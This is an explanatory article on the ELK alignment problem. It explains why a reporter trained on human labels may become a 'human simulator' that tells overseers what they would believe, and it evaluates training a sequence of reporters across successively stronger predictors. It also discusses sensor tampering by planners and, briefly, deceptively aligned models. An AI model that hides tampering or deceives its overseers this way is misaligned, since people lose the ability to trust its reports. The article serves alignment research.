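# Eliciting latent knowledge by training a sequence of reporters for successively more powerful predictors

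## The problem of getting a prediction model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. A neural network that learns to predict a stream of data often has to represent and use facts about the world that never appear in its predictions. These facts are the network's latent knowledge. The goal of ELK is to find a training method that yields truthful answers to questions about this knowledge, even when no person could check the answers.

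Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave this problem its name in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on alignment theory. They credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with an earlier interest in much the same problem. Most of their discussion is about one imaginary building.

### The SmartVault

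The SmartVault guards a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors and actuators. Some combinations of actuator movements would stop even a very sophisticated thief, but the owner cannot work out which ones, so an AI system chooses them.

That system relies on a predictor, which takes in what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the SmartVault might carry out, then predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure runs many candidate action sequences through the predictor. People, or a second model trained on their ratings, rate the predicted videos, and the SmartVault carries out the sequence with the best-rated video.

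The ratings are based only on videos, and an action sequence that protects the diamond can produce the same video as one that replaces it with a fake or corrupts the camera feed. People would spot the trick in a simple plan by following it step by step, but the AI is needed for plans too complicated for them to follow. Nothing in the procedure steers the search away from tampering, so where faking a convincing video is easier than protecting the diamond, the search will tend to find a plan that fakes the video.

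More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because a sufficiently elaborate plan could defeat them all and partly because the owner would be buying sensors to guard against their own security system. People could also decline to build systems that search over plans humans can't understand, but if such systems work very well, somebody will probably build them anyway.

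A more direct solution is to get the missing fact from the predictor itself. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has tampered with it. To do so, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still in the room?" and get an answer based on those activations, the owner could reject every plan for which the answer was no, without understanding how the theft worked.

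### Two reporters with the same training loss

The natural first attempt is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is an extra output head, a small network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in ordinary language. It has to be trained on situations that people can judge with confidence, since nobody can label the others correctly. For example, a weak AI could operate the actuators, so that any tampering it tries is clumsy and obvious, and people could label what happened. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these easy cases will also do so in the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has the information and translating it into words may be the most natural way to answer.

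To see how it could go wrong, they assume that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the others. They assume the human labeller also thinks this way, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

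An honest reporter, called the direct translator, would convert the first set of variables into the second. It would search the points in space for the diamond, look up which of the human's categories its location falls under, and answer accordingly.

Another reporter, the human simulator, uses almost none of the information the predictor has computed. It extracts only the video so far, the actions and the predicted video, then simulates a human's inference from them and outputs the conclusion.

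They give different answers in the following case. Repeatedly accessing one location in a computer's memory can corrupt neighbouring locations. Suppose the chosen action sequence does this in a way that freezes the camera's picture, and a thief then walks out with the diamond. The labellers can see the memory accesses in the list of actions but don't realise they matter. The table compares this case with some others and lists the answers to "Is the diamond in the room?"

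| What happens | What the predictor represents | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond present | Diamond present | Yes | Yes |
| A thief covers the lens in plain sight, then takes the diamond | Diamond gone | Diamond gone | No | No |
| Memory corruption freezes the picture, and a thief takes the diamond | Diamond gone | Diamond present | No | Yes |
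| A thief uses a trick that the predictor has not picked up either | Diamond present | Diamond present | Yes | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the case of the frozen picture, and the training set cannot include a correct label for that case because the people writing the labels would get it wrong.

The point holds for any training set of this kind. The human's label on training question $i$ is $h_i$, and the loss $L(r)$ of a reporter $r$ is its average penalty for departing from these labels. The human simulator outputs $h_i$ by construction, so its loss is zero. The direct translator outputs what the predictor represents. If the labels contain no errors and the predictor understands the training situations at least as well as the labellers do, this output is also $h_i$, so the direct translator's loss is zero too. The data therefore provide no information about which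 of the two reporters gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, should produce.

Label errors favour the simulator, because it reproduces a labeller's mistake while training penalises the translator for contradicting it. Christiano and colleagues mostly set errors aside. They see several promising ways to reduce them, such as an AI critic that points out how a label might be wrong, and they note that the simulator and translator would score equally well even with perfect labels. Better-informed labellers might catch the memory trick, but they don't solve the problem either, because a reporter could simulate them too.

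If training produces the human simulator, the owner still has the original problem. The search is again rewarded for finding plans that fool people, and the reporter now labels those plans as good.

Calling a reporter "honest" here means only that it faithfully reports what the predictor represents, which may be mistaken. In the last row of the table, the direct translator is honest even though its answer is false. ELK aims to help overseers learn what the predictor represents, and the predictor's mistakes about the world are a separate problem.

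### What a solution would have to do

ARC judges proposals by a game with two roles, builder and breaker, which one person can play alone. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker answers with a test case, a description of how the predictor and the human might work inside. The builder says which reporter the strategy is meant to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can then dispute this counterexample, either by asking for details until an inconsistency appears or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all. If the counterexample survives, the builder needs a new strategy; otherwise, the breaker looks for a new counterexample. The argument about the SmartVault's reporter was a round of this game that the breaker won.

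Under the worst-case standard, a strategy must work in every scenario the breaker can describe that is logically and physically possible, however unlikely. A neural network could use a Bayes net to reason about some part of the world, so a strategy must work in that case, even though nobody at ARC thinks a real network consists of a single Bayes net.

The breaker's counterexample still has to be coherent, and the breaker has to be able to make it more precise on request. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes one of his own stories that failed this test. He had imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at a very low level, then noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. A weaker version, in which the model is alien to people and uses some high-level shortcuts, was coherent and still served as a counterexample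 to the proposal he was testing.

A second restriction is that the breaker wins only by showing that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the information to do better. The breaker can use a case in which a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, but not one in which someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, because people would disagree about whether it is still the same diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this the narrow version of the problem. They do not formally define knowledge and instead rely on cases where it is hard to dispute that the model has it. The clearest is a model that correctly forecasts the observable effects of an event but answers that the event does not take place.

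They also think that narrow answers may be enough for safety. If an AI keeps people alive and unharmed, and can say truthfully whether it is doing so, people can settle the hard questions about what a good future looks like later. They present this as a hope, and it depends on many steps. The restriction to narrow questions makes sense even without that hope, since a strategy that fails on plain questions doesn't need to be tested on subtle ones.

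Christiano and colleagues also require a solution to be competitive with an "unaligned benchmark", the model that developers would have trained had they not cared about honest reporting. Training the new model, including its reporter, must take about as much computation as training the benchmark. The finished model must run about as fast as the benchmark and, when nobody asks it a question, do its original job about as well. Ideally, the extra training computation would grow more slowly than the computation needed to train the benchmark, so that it shrinks as a share of the total.

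Without this condition the problem would be much easier in theory, because people with unlimited time could perhaps study the predictor until they understood it. But if a safe method costs many times as much as the unsafe one, people will be tempted to skip it, and those who do would have more capable systems for the same money.

### Why insist on the worst case

The main reason for the worst-case standard is the fear that a method that relies on people outwitting an AI could work well until the AI surpasses them in some important area, then fail with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Experiments on weaker models might never show this failure. A method that works however the model thinks would not depend on anyone predicting when the AI will surpass people.

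Christiano adds in *My research methodology* that the stricter standard can speed up research. Finding one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice, and since the algorithm is supposed to work everywhere, it can be tested on very simple toy cases. He answers the objection that his toy models look nothing like real networks by saying that he has not seen an alignment method that relies on messiness to work, so a method that fails when the reasoning is simple is unlikely to succeed when it is complicated.

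The usual objection is that this standard rules out methods that might work. Whether a reporter trained on easy questions learns to translate or to imitate depends on how neural networks learn, which researchers can investigate at least partly by experiment. Critics say that if the possibility of imitation is enough to reject a method, researchers will design increasingly complicated schemes to avoid a problem that may never arise, and pass over a simple approach that would have worked.

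This criticism has a fair amount of merit. The rules allow a builder to answer a counterexample with evidence, but a game that consists of arguments tends to reward arguments, and people can easily mistake a vivid counterexample for a prediction. The defenders' best answer is that evidence from today's models may not apply to the much more capable models they are worried about, and neither side can settle in advance whether it will.

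Christiano is less absolute than the method suggests. In *My research methodology* he gives roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight is coming and only empirical work matters, and he wants theory and experiment to proceed in parallel. In the ELK report he also puts the chance that the problem is solvable in the worst case at about 50%. If they were handed a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many different reporters, using several of the penalties that fail on their own counterexamples, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter flagged tampering.

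A counterexample in this literature shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work. It gives little evidence about how often the method would fail, and a method with a known counterexample can still be worth using.

### Why preferring the simpler reporter fails

If the data cannot distinguish between the two reporters, developers can try to favour the simpler one by adding a regularizer, a penalty on complexity, to the training objective. Training then minimises $L(r) + \lambda C(r)$, where $C(r)$ measures the reporter's complexity and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. A standard choice for $C$ is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. Since $L$ is zero for both the direct translator and the human simulator, training favours whichever has the lower $C$.

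At first this seems to favor honesty. The human simulator has to contain a model of how a person understands the world, plus a procedure for drawing inferences in it. The direct translator needs only a dictionary that maps each human concept to the predictor's variables. It does not have to store how the concepts relate, because the predictor has already done that reasoning.

Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, further favors direct translation over simulating a human. The translator's dictionary then needs only one entry, while the simulator still needs more or less the whole human model, because a person's judgment about the diamond may draw on anything they know about cameras and thieves.

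The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. Let $H$ be the complexity of the human simulator, which consists of the human model, the inference procedure and a way to read off the forecast video. $H$ doesn't grow as the predictor improves, because people stay the same and the predictor produces a video in any case. Let $T$ be the complexity of the direct translator. $T$ can grow, because it depends on how much the predictor's representation of the world differs from the human one, and a better predictor's representation can differ more.

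Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as solid bodies, the translator needs a rule for which bodies are people. If the predictor works with molecules, the translator also needs a rule for which arrangements of molecules make up a body. A predictor that works with atoms requires another layer of rules, and one that works with the fields of fundamental physics requires one more. The human simulator needs none of these rules, because it counts the people in the video.

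While $T$ is smaller than $H$, the penalty selects the honest reporter. But the argument gives no upper limit for $T$, and once $T$ exceeds $H$, the penalty selects the human simulator. Increasing $\lambda$ then only strengthens the preference for the wrong reporter. Restricting the reporter to a single question delays this switch but does not prevent it, because even one dictionary entry can become longer than a description of a human's beliefs. Other measures of simplicity, such as stopping training early, run into the same counterexample.

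The simulator may also be able to reuse part of the predictor. A predictor that forecasts a world with people in it already contains a model of people, and a reporter that can use this model doesn't have to build its own, which lowers $H$. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a side issue. Preventing the reuse would not make the reporter honest, because for a large enough predictor the simulator is simpler than the honest reporter even if it has to build its model of people from scratch.

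The authors concede that the physics example is unrealistic and cannot go on forever, because the physical world has only so many layers. They worry most about messier mismatches in real networks. Part of a network's computation may correspond to no human abstraction, high or low, and have no short explanation. They thought it plausible that translation was already quite complex for the networks of 2021. This messiness might also delay the problem. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that fails for a single Bayes net of $10^9$ parameters might keep working until a real network reaches $10^{12}$ parameters, since most of the real network's parameters would not belong to one unified model of the world.

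Nobody has derived where the crossover lies for an actual predictor, but the counterexample requires only a coherent case in which translation is more complex than imitation. Under the worst-case standard, such a case is enough to reject the plain complexity penalty, though the penalty might work well for systems below the crossover.

But this failure depends on the predictor's size. For a small predictor, the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator, so a complexity penalty favours honesty. For a large predictor, the direct translator has to encode a much larger translation from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the human simulator grows no more complex. Training a sequence of reporters tries to avoid penalising the honest reporter for that whole translation at once. It starts with a predictor small enough that the honest reporter is simple, then penalises each later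 reporter only for what has changed since the previous one.

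## How training a sequence of reporters is supposed to keep them honest

Three entries proposed this strategy in a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in January and February 2022. ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results* (2022). It awarded 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of \$1,000, for a total of \$274,000. A proposal earned a prize if ARC thought it dealt with every counterexample listed so far. A prize therefore meant that ARC needed a new counterexample to reject the proposal, not that the proposal solved ELK. ARC admits that it made many fuzzy judgment calls.

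ARC credits the idea of training a sequence of reporters to Derek Shiller, to Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas jointly, and to Oam Patel. Its short summary of the three entries doesn't say how they differed, and ARC chose not to post all the submissions. ARC says most entries explored approaches it had already considered, so these entrants may not have been the first to think of this one.

Most of the other prizewinning strategies look for a property that distinguishes an honest reporter from a dishonest one attached to the same predictor. Sixteen people or teams, the largest group, wanted to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. Others wanted to limit which of the predictor's activations the reporter could use. Training a sequence of reporters instead changes what the complexity penalty compares the reporter with, while keeping the reporter's final job the same.

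### The procedure

The developers want an honest reporter for a powerful predictor, $M_N$. They proceed as follows.

1. They obtain a series of predictors $M_1, M_2, \dots, M_N$, each a little more capable than the one before.
2. They collect questions that people can answer with confidence, and label them, just as they would to train a single reporter.
3. They attach a reporter to $M_1$ and train it on the labels with an ordinary complexity penalty. The result is $R_1$.
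4. They attach a copy of $R_1$ to $M_2$ and train it on the labels again, this time penalising only the complexity of the changes. The result is $R_2$.
5. They repeat the fourth step for each later predictor until they have $R_N$.

The developers then use $M_N$ with $R_N$ and can discard the rest.

The labels can stay the same as the predictors become more powerful, so the people writing them don't have to get any better. Another group of contest entries instead trained one model on the judgments of a series of increasingly careful human overseers, in the hope that it would generalise to the truth. ARC objected that such a model might learn to imitate an overseer somewhat better than any in the series, who could still miss some tampering.

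In the theft where memory corruption freezes the camera's picture, $M_1$ is too weak to detect the corruption. It represents the diamond as present, so an honest $R_1$ answers "yes", as a human simulator would. Suppose $M_{12}$ is the first predictor that can model memory corruption, so it represents the diamond as gone. Nobody can supply the right label for this case. But if $R_{11}$ answers by looking up where the predictor places the diamond, and $R_{12}$ still works that way, $R_{12}$ will answer "no". If $R_{11}$ instead answers by working out what a person would conclude from the video, $R_{12}$ will probably do the same and answer "yes". The developers hope each new reporter will keep the previous one's way of computing answers, so they need an honest method in place before the predictors start to learn things that people can't check.

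### What the penalty measures

ARC states the objective in words: instead of encouraging $R_N$ to be simple, encourage the difference between $R_k$ and $R_{k+1}$ to be simple. One way to write this down uses $L_k(r)$ for the question-answering loss of reporter $r$ when it is attached to $M_k$. The first stage minimises $L_1(r) + \lambda C(r)$, just as in training a single reporter with a complexity penalty. Every later stage minimises

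$L_{k+1}(r) + \lambda\, C(r \mid R_k)$.

Here $C(r \mid R_k)$ is the complexity of $r$ given $R_k$, roughly the length of the shortest instructions for turning $R_k$ into $r$. If $r$ is identical to $R_k$, the penalty is zero, however complicated $R_k$ is. Training a reporter directly for the last predictor would instead minimise $L_N(r) + \lambda C(r)$, which penalises the reporter's entire complexity.

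Nobody can compute the shortest instructions for real networks, so developers would need a stand-in. If they use the sum of squared parameters to measure total complexity, the natural counterpart is the sum of squared differences between the new reporter's parameters and the old one's. This measure is crude, because a change that is simple to describe might alter many parameters, and even small parameter changes might substantially affect what the reporter does.

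The penalty is the complexity of the difference between the new reporter and the previous one, $C(r \mid R_k)$, which is easy to confuse with the difference in their complexities, $C(r) - C(R_k)$. At stage $k+1$ the developers have already fixed $R_k$, so $C(R_k)$ is a constant, and subtracting it from every candidate's penalty doesn't change which candidate has the lowest. Penalizing the increase in complexity would therefore select the same reporter as penalizing total complexity, and the sequence would achieve nothing.

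ARC hopes that honest answering is the "simplest or fastest" method for a weak predictor, and Christiano and colleagues had already considered penalising computation time. Such a penalty could help to make $R_1$ honest, since a direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. But running time is a property of the whole reporter, and penalising each increase in it amounts to penalising the total, because the increases add up to the total. At later stages, penalising running time is therefore no obvious substitute for penalising the complexity of the changes.

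The weight $\lambda$ also can't be too large. Keeping $R_k$ unchanged incurs no penalty, but it may misread the activations of $M_{k+1}$ and get labelled questions wrong. Training will update the reporter only if the update reduces the loss by more than $\lambda$ times the update's complexity, so too large a $\lambda$ would leave the reporter out of date.

### What could serve as the series

ARC asks only for "gradually more complex predictors" and doesn't specify where they come from. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through its training, are the most convenient choice. Any large training run produces these intermediate models anyway, so the developers pay only for storage and can save as many as they like. Neighbouring checkpoints also have nearly the same parameters, which should help keep updates to the reporter small.

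The sequence of predictors could also be a family of models of increasing size. The developers would then have to train each predictor separately, and two networks that learn the same facts in separate runs may store them in different places. A reporter trained on one predictor may therefore have to relearn where the facts are stored in the next, even if both predictors use the same concepts.

Separate runs also take more computation. If each predictor takes $q$ times as much computation to train as the one before, all the smaller ones together add at most $1/(q-1)$ times the computation used for the largest. Doubling the computation at each step therefore adds at most as much as the largest predictor takes, but increasing it by only 10% can add up to ten times that amount. The strategy favours small increases because it needs neighbouring predictors to be similar, but ARC requires the whole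 procedure to take about as much computation as training the predictor alone.

Developers could also keep the model size fixed and vary the amount of training data. If a single run goes through the data once, this is much the same as using checkpoints. If developers do a separate run for each amount of data, the compute required is similar to that for training models of different sizes.

Training the reporters also takes computation. If each of thirty reporters took a tenth of the computation needed to train the final predictor, together they would take three times as much as the predictor itself. So updating the reporter for each new predictor would have to take much less computation than training one from scratch. That is plausible if the changes from one predictor to the next are small.

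### When the honest reporter survives

Let $D_k$ be the direct translator, or honest reporter, for the predictor $M_k$, and let $S_k$ be the human simulator for the same predictor. The outcome of the next step depends on two quantities. The first, $u_k = C(D_{k+1} \mid D_k)$, is the complexity added by adapting the honest reporter to the next predictor. The second, $s_k = C(S_{k+1} \mid D_k)$, is the complexity added by turning the honest reporter into a human simulator for that next predictor.

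Suppose $R_k$ is honest, so $R_k = D_k$, and the labels contain no errors that would favour the simulator. The two candidates for $R_{k+1}$ then have the same loss and differ only in their penalty, so training selects the honest one if $u_k < s_k$. If $R_1$ is honest and this inequality holds at every step, then every reporter up to $R_N$ is honest.

This condition doesn't depend on the total complexity of the updates. $D_N$ may be far more complex than the human simulator, because it carries the results of every update since $M_1$, but no stage of training penalizes that accumulated complexity. Whether the condition holds depends on the step where the complexity of switching to the human simulator exceeds that of updating by the smallest margin. If switching is about equally complex at every step, this is the step with the most complex update.

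An update might be cheap even when the whole translation isn't, because the new reporter can keep the old one's rules. When the predictors move from solid bodies to molecules, for instance, the honest reporter needs only one more layer of rules to count the people in a room. In general, if $g_k$ is a function that converts the new predictor's representation into the old one's, the new honest reporter can apply $g_k$ and then do what the old reporter did, so $D_{k+1}(x) = D_k(g_k(x))$. The update costs no more than a description of $g_k$ plus the instruction to apply it first. (A reporter built this way might become slow after many steps, since it runs one conversion after another, but training could look for shortcuts.)

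ARC gives an intuitive argument that switching from direct translation to human simulation "always involves at least a constant of additional complexity", so if successive predictors are similar enough, updating the direct translator is always easier than switching. The additional complexity comes mainly from a model of how a person draws conclusions from evidence, which the simulator needs and the translator lacks.

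A simple argument supports this assumption for early reporters. One way to specify the human simulator is to specify the honest reporter and then describe the changes. Ignoring small bookkeeping terms, this gives $H \le C(D_k) + s_k$, where $H$ is the simulator's total complexity, so $s_k \ge H - C(D_k)$. When the honest reporter is much simpler than the simulator, switching must be complex, because the honest reporter contains too little of what the simulator needs.

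Once $C(D_k)$ exceeds $H$, this lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing. A very long honest reporter might happen to contain most of the parts of a human simulator. There's no particular reason to expect a dictionary from fields or molecules to human concepts to contain a person's inference procedure, so ARC's constant seems reasonable for the later steps too. For those steps, however, it rests on an assumption about what honest reporters contain.

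The comparison should also include dishonest reporters that aren't full human simulators. A reporter that translates on most questions and imitates people on a few might fit the labels equally well and take fewer changes. Strictly, $s_k$ should be the size of the smallest change that produces any dishonest reporter that fits the labels, which can't be larger than the change needed for a complete switch and may be smaller.

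If one step fails, later steps do not repair it. Suppose $R_k$ is a human simulator. It uses only the video, the actions and the predicted video, so adapting it to $M_{k+1}$ takes little more than locating these in the new predictor. Returning to honesty would require building the translation for $M_{k+1}$ largely from scratch. The penalty discourages such a large change, and the change would not improve the fit to the labels because the simulator already matches all of them. This holds even for a small predictor whose honest reporter is simpler overall than the simulator. A penalty on total complexity would restore honesty in that case, but a penalty on changes favours keeping the existing simulator.

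A long sequence therefore has many chances to fail and no way to recover. If each of 29 steps had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, there would be about a 75% chance that all of them went right. Real steps wouldn't be independent, but shorter steps help only if they reduce the risk per step enough to make up for there being more of them.

### An example with thirty predictors

The numbers in this example are invented. A human simulator has a complexity of 100 units, whichever predictor it is attached to. An honest reporter for $M_k$ has a complexity of $10k$ units, and updating it for the next predictor takes 10 more. An honest reporter can share up to 40 of the simulator's units, such as definitions of human concepts. The first three honest reporters are too short to contain all 40, so switching from them to the simulator takes 90, 80 and 70 units. Switching from any later one takes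 60.

| Predictor | Honest reporter in total | Human simulator in total | Selected by a penalty on the total | Honest update from the previous reporter | Switch from the previous reporter | Selected in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 10 | 100 | Honest | – | – | Honest |
| $M_2$ | 20 | 100 | Honest | 10 | 90 | Honest |
| $M_5$ | 50 | 100 | Honest | 10 | 60 | Honest |
| $M_{10}$ | 100 | 100 | Tie | 10 | 60 | Honest |
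| $M_{11}$ | 110 | 100 | Simulator | 10 | 60 | Honest |
| $M_{30}$ | 300 | 100 | Simulator | 10 | 60 | Honest |

If the developers train a reporter directly on $M_{30}$, training favors the simulator, which is 100 units long, over the honest reporter, which is 300. If they train in sequence, training favors the honest reporter at every step, because it needs only 10 units and the simulator needs at least 60. The final honest reporter is still 300 units long, with 10 from the first stage and 290 from the updates. The sequence only ensures that no single step involves a choice between 300 units and 100.

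The developers don't need all thirty predictors. Going from $M_1$ to $M_6$ in one step would add a penalty of 50 units for the honest reporter, still less than the penalty for a switch, so every fifth predictor would be enough. Using only every sixth predictor would fail once the penalty for a switch had fallen to 60, because an honest update would then be penalized just as much. Even though the penalty still applies only to the changes, jumping from $M_1$ straight to $M_{30}$ fails badly, because the honest update would be penalized 290 units and the switch only 90.

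Now suppose that 28 of the 29 updates take only 5 units each, while the one from $M_{15}$ to $M_{16}$ takes 70. The total needed for updating falls from 290 units to 210, but at $M_{16}$ the simulator takes only 60 units, less than the update, so $R_{16}$ and every later reporter are dishonest. Inserting a predictor halfway between $M_{15}$ and $M_{16}$ would solve this by splitting the update into two of 35 units each, but such a predictor may not exist if $M_{15}$ and $M_{16}$ predict the world in quite different ways.

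### Honest early, honest later

ARC relates the strategy to a common optimistic view among machine learning researchers, who think developers can make a system honest early in training, while it is still simple. They expect it to stay honest because staying honest takes only small updates, while becoming dishonest would take a larger one.

The same comparison of $u_k$ with $s_k$ applies to ordinary training. Gradient descent changes the current parameters a little at a time, so it is more likely to reach a solution close to the current one than a fresh training run would be. Fine-tuning a reporter alongside its predictor therefore produces a kind of sequence of reporters, even if developers didn't design one.

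But ordinary training doesn't measure how much the reporter must change to stay honest for the new predictor, or to switch to a dishonest strategy. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current parameters, and the direction that reduces the loss fastest need not lead most directly to an honest reporter for the new predictor. Small steps can also add up to a large change when nothing ties the parameters to an earlier reporter. So the optimistic view also requires that the parameters at the end of training depend a good deal on the ones training passed through earlier.

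Researchers call this path dependence. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Hubinger and Hebbar define it as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of the training process and its dynamics. If path dependence is high, small changes to training can greatly change how the final model generalises, including on inputs unlike its training data. Developers could then predict the final model partly from its earlier stages, and intervening early could be very effective. A theory of which solutions networks learn would also have to take into account the order in which they learn features.

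If path dependence is low, the early stages have little effect on the final reporter, which depends on the data and on the inductive biases of the training process. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines inductive biases as the factors other than the data that influence which solution a network finds. If the dominant bias in the example above were towards low total complexity, ordinary fine-tuning would produce the human simulator at $M_{30}$ no matter how honest the reporter was at $M_1$.

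High path dependence isn't reassuring in itself either, because a bad early state can persist as well as a good one. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment* summarises a talk by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, about models that behave well in training because they understand the training process and are pursuing other goals. He thinks path dependence could turn out to be either high or low, so he works through both cases, and he concludes that training favours such models in both.

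The later evidence is mixed and doesn't come from reporters. A 2025 conference abstract, *Same features, different encodings*, compares networks that learned steadily with networks that grokked, meaning they fitted their training data early but generalised only after much further training. The researchers induced both patterns in three simple tasks: classifying the phases of a model of magnetism, adding numbers in modular arithmetic, and recognising handwritten digits. The learning pattern affected how the networks encoded their features more than which features they learned.

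That is a little discouraging for the optimistic view, since translating and imitating differ in what the reporter computes, not just in how it stores that computation. But these are small tasks with correct answers for the networks to learn. A reporter's labels fit two very different solutions equally well, and one would expect the training path to matter most in that situation.

Bencomo and colleagues treat a network's initial weights as a source of inductive bias separate from its architecture. Starting $R_{k+1}$ from the parameters of $R_k$ uses that source of bias. They also describe the inductive biases of neural networks as still poorly understood, which is a good reason to be wary of a safety argument that relies on an untested one.

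Part of the disagreement comes from conflating whether training runs that differ only by chance end up with similar models and whether a deliberate intervention can lead to a different one. Even if almost every random starting point leads to the same kind of model, a short early phase with an unusual penalty could put the network in a state that chance would almost never produce, and training from there could lead to a different result. The optimistic view needs only this second kind of path dependence, which experiments that find similar models across random seeds don't rule out.

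Training a sequence of reporters depends less on the outcome of this debate, because its objective creates path dependence directly. If an optimiser always found the exact minimum, wherever it started, ordinary fine-tuning from $R_{29}$ under a penalty on total complexity would return the human simulator for $M_{30}$, since the starting point would have no effect. With the sequential objective, the same optimiser would return the honest reporter, because $R_{29}$ appears in the quantity it minimises.

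The two penalties on squared parameters are a more practical example of the same contrast. The usual penalty pulls every parameter towards zero, so longer training can remove more of what the network kept from the previous reporter. The sequential penalty pulls each parameter towards its value in the previous reporter, however long training lasts. Stopping each round of fine-tuning early has a similar but weaker effect, because it gives the parameters little time to move.

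The sequential penalty guarantees only that the new reporter stays close to the old one by the chosen measure, and reporters with similar parameters may compute different things. An imperfect optimiser may also miss the honest update even when that update has the lowest penalty. A developer using the strategy on real networks would need evidence on both points, though this is a narrower requirement than showing that honesty survives ordinary training.

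## What must hold at the start and at each step

Training a sequence of reporters works only if the first reporter is honest and, at each step, updating the reporter so that it stays honest is simpler than switching to a dishonest one. Both conditions can fail even when each predictor differs only slightly from the one before it.

### An honest first reporter

The Alignment Research Center hopes, but doesn't claim, that the first reporter, $R_1$, will be honest because translating what a weak predictor represents is simpler than simulating a human. Being simpler is enough only if the direct translator fits the labels as well as the human simulator does, and with a weak predictor it may not. The direct translator can report only what the first predictor, $M_1$, represents. Where $M_1$ represents a situation less well than the labellers understand it, the honest answer contradicts a correct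 label, and training penalises the reporter for giving it. The human simulator avoids this penalty by predicting what a person would conclude from the video.

In the example with thirty predictors, an honest $R_1$ has a complexity of 10 units and a human simulator has 100, so the honest reporter is 90 units simpler. Suppose the developers have a million labels, and each wrong answer counts as much in training as one unit of complexity. If $M_1$ is wrong about just one labelled situation in 1,000, the honest reporter gives 1,000 wrong answers, which far outweigh its 90-unit advantage, so training favors the simulator.

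The training setup in the ELK report makes this less likely, because Christiano and colleagues train the reporter on the predictor's internal state after it has processed the video of what actually happened, not on the state behind its forecast. A bad forecast therefore does no harm, and the honest reporter loses only where the predictor can't infer what happened even from the video. If $M_1$ can't predict the visible consequences of an event, developers could also leave questions about that event out of the first stage and add them once a later predictor can.

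The developers could instead start with a stronger predictor. In the example, honest translation is still simpler than simulation at $M_9$ (90 units against 100). $M_9$ would represent more of the labelled situations correctly than $M_1$, but an honest reporter for it would have to give fewer than ten wrong answers in a million, instead of fewer than ninety. The developers need a predictor that represents nearly everything in the training set correctly and is still simple to translate. Nobody has shown that real networks pass through such a stage, so the first step is at least as doubtful as any later one.

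People can also check this step most easily, because they still understand more than the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues describe a setup that could serve as a test, in which one person operates the SmartVault and tries to fool others who watch. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and each person thinks of only a few, the operator can hide a theft by exploiting one that an observer doesn't consider. The operator knows what happened, so the developers can compare $R_1$'s answer with the truth. A reporter that imitates the observer would miss the theft, while an honest one would report it as long as $M_1$ had represented it.

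Christiano and colleagues proposed this as a source of training labels, then found a counterexample. A reporter could reason within the human view of the world more thoroughly than any observer, in effect checking all hundred weaknesses, and so match the operator and pass the test without translating anything. A failed test would still expose an ordinary human simulator before the developers trained 29 more reporters from it.

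### Concepts that arrive late

A weak predictor may not represent tampering at all. This matters less when a later predictor only learns a new way for something familiar to happen. If the reporter already reads the predictor's estimate of the diamond's location, it needs no new label when $M_{12}$ learns that memory corruption can hide a theft.

The harder case is a concept that the early predictors lack. Suppose $M_1$ does not represent the possibility that the camera can go wrong, and treats the picture as if it were the room. When $R_1$ reports that "the diamond is in the room", it is then reporting a fact about the picture. Suppose $M_6$ is the first predictor to represent the diamond and its image separately. The reporter's old rule could now follow either one. Following the image may require no change to the reporter, while following the diamond requires an update, so the penalty favours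 the image.

Labels can correct this to some extent. If a thief holds a photograph of the diamond up to the lens in plain sight, people will label the diamond as gone, and a reporter that follows the image will get the answer wrong. The reporter could fix this error by learning either where the diamond is or when a person would notice a trick. Both fixes fit every label, because people can only label the tricks they notice. So at $M_6$ the developers face the original ELK problem again for this concept. The honesty of earlier reporters doesn't help, because none of them could tell the diamond from its image.

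The best reply is that $M_6$ is still fairly simple. One new dictionary entry is probably simpler than a model of how people detect tricks, so the penalty may well select the honest fix. This reply weakens the later the concept arrives, because by then even one entry may be long.

Developers can also reduce the number of concepts they need. Christiano and colleagues don't ask a reporter to explain events beyond human understanding, and would accept an answer that attributes such an event to chance. The SmartVault's owner doesn't need to ask about tampering if the reporter is truthful about where the diamond is. So the developers could choose a starting predictor that already distinguishes the diamond from its picture, and leave most other concepts for later.

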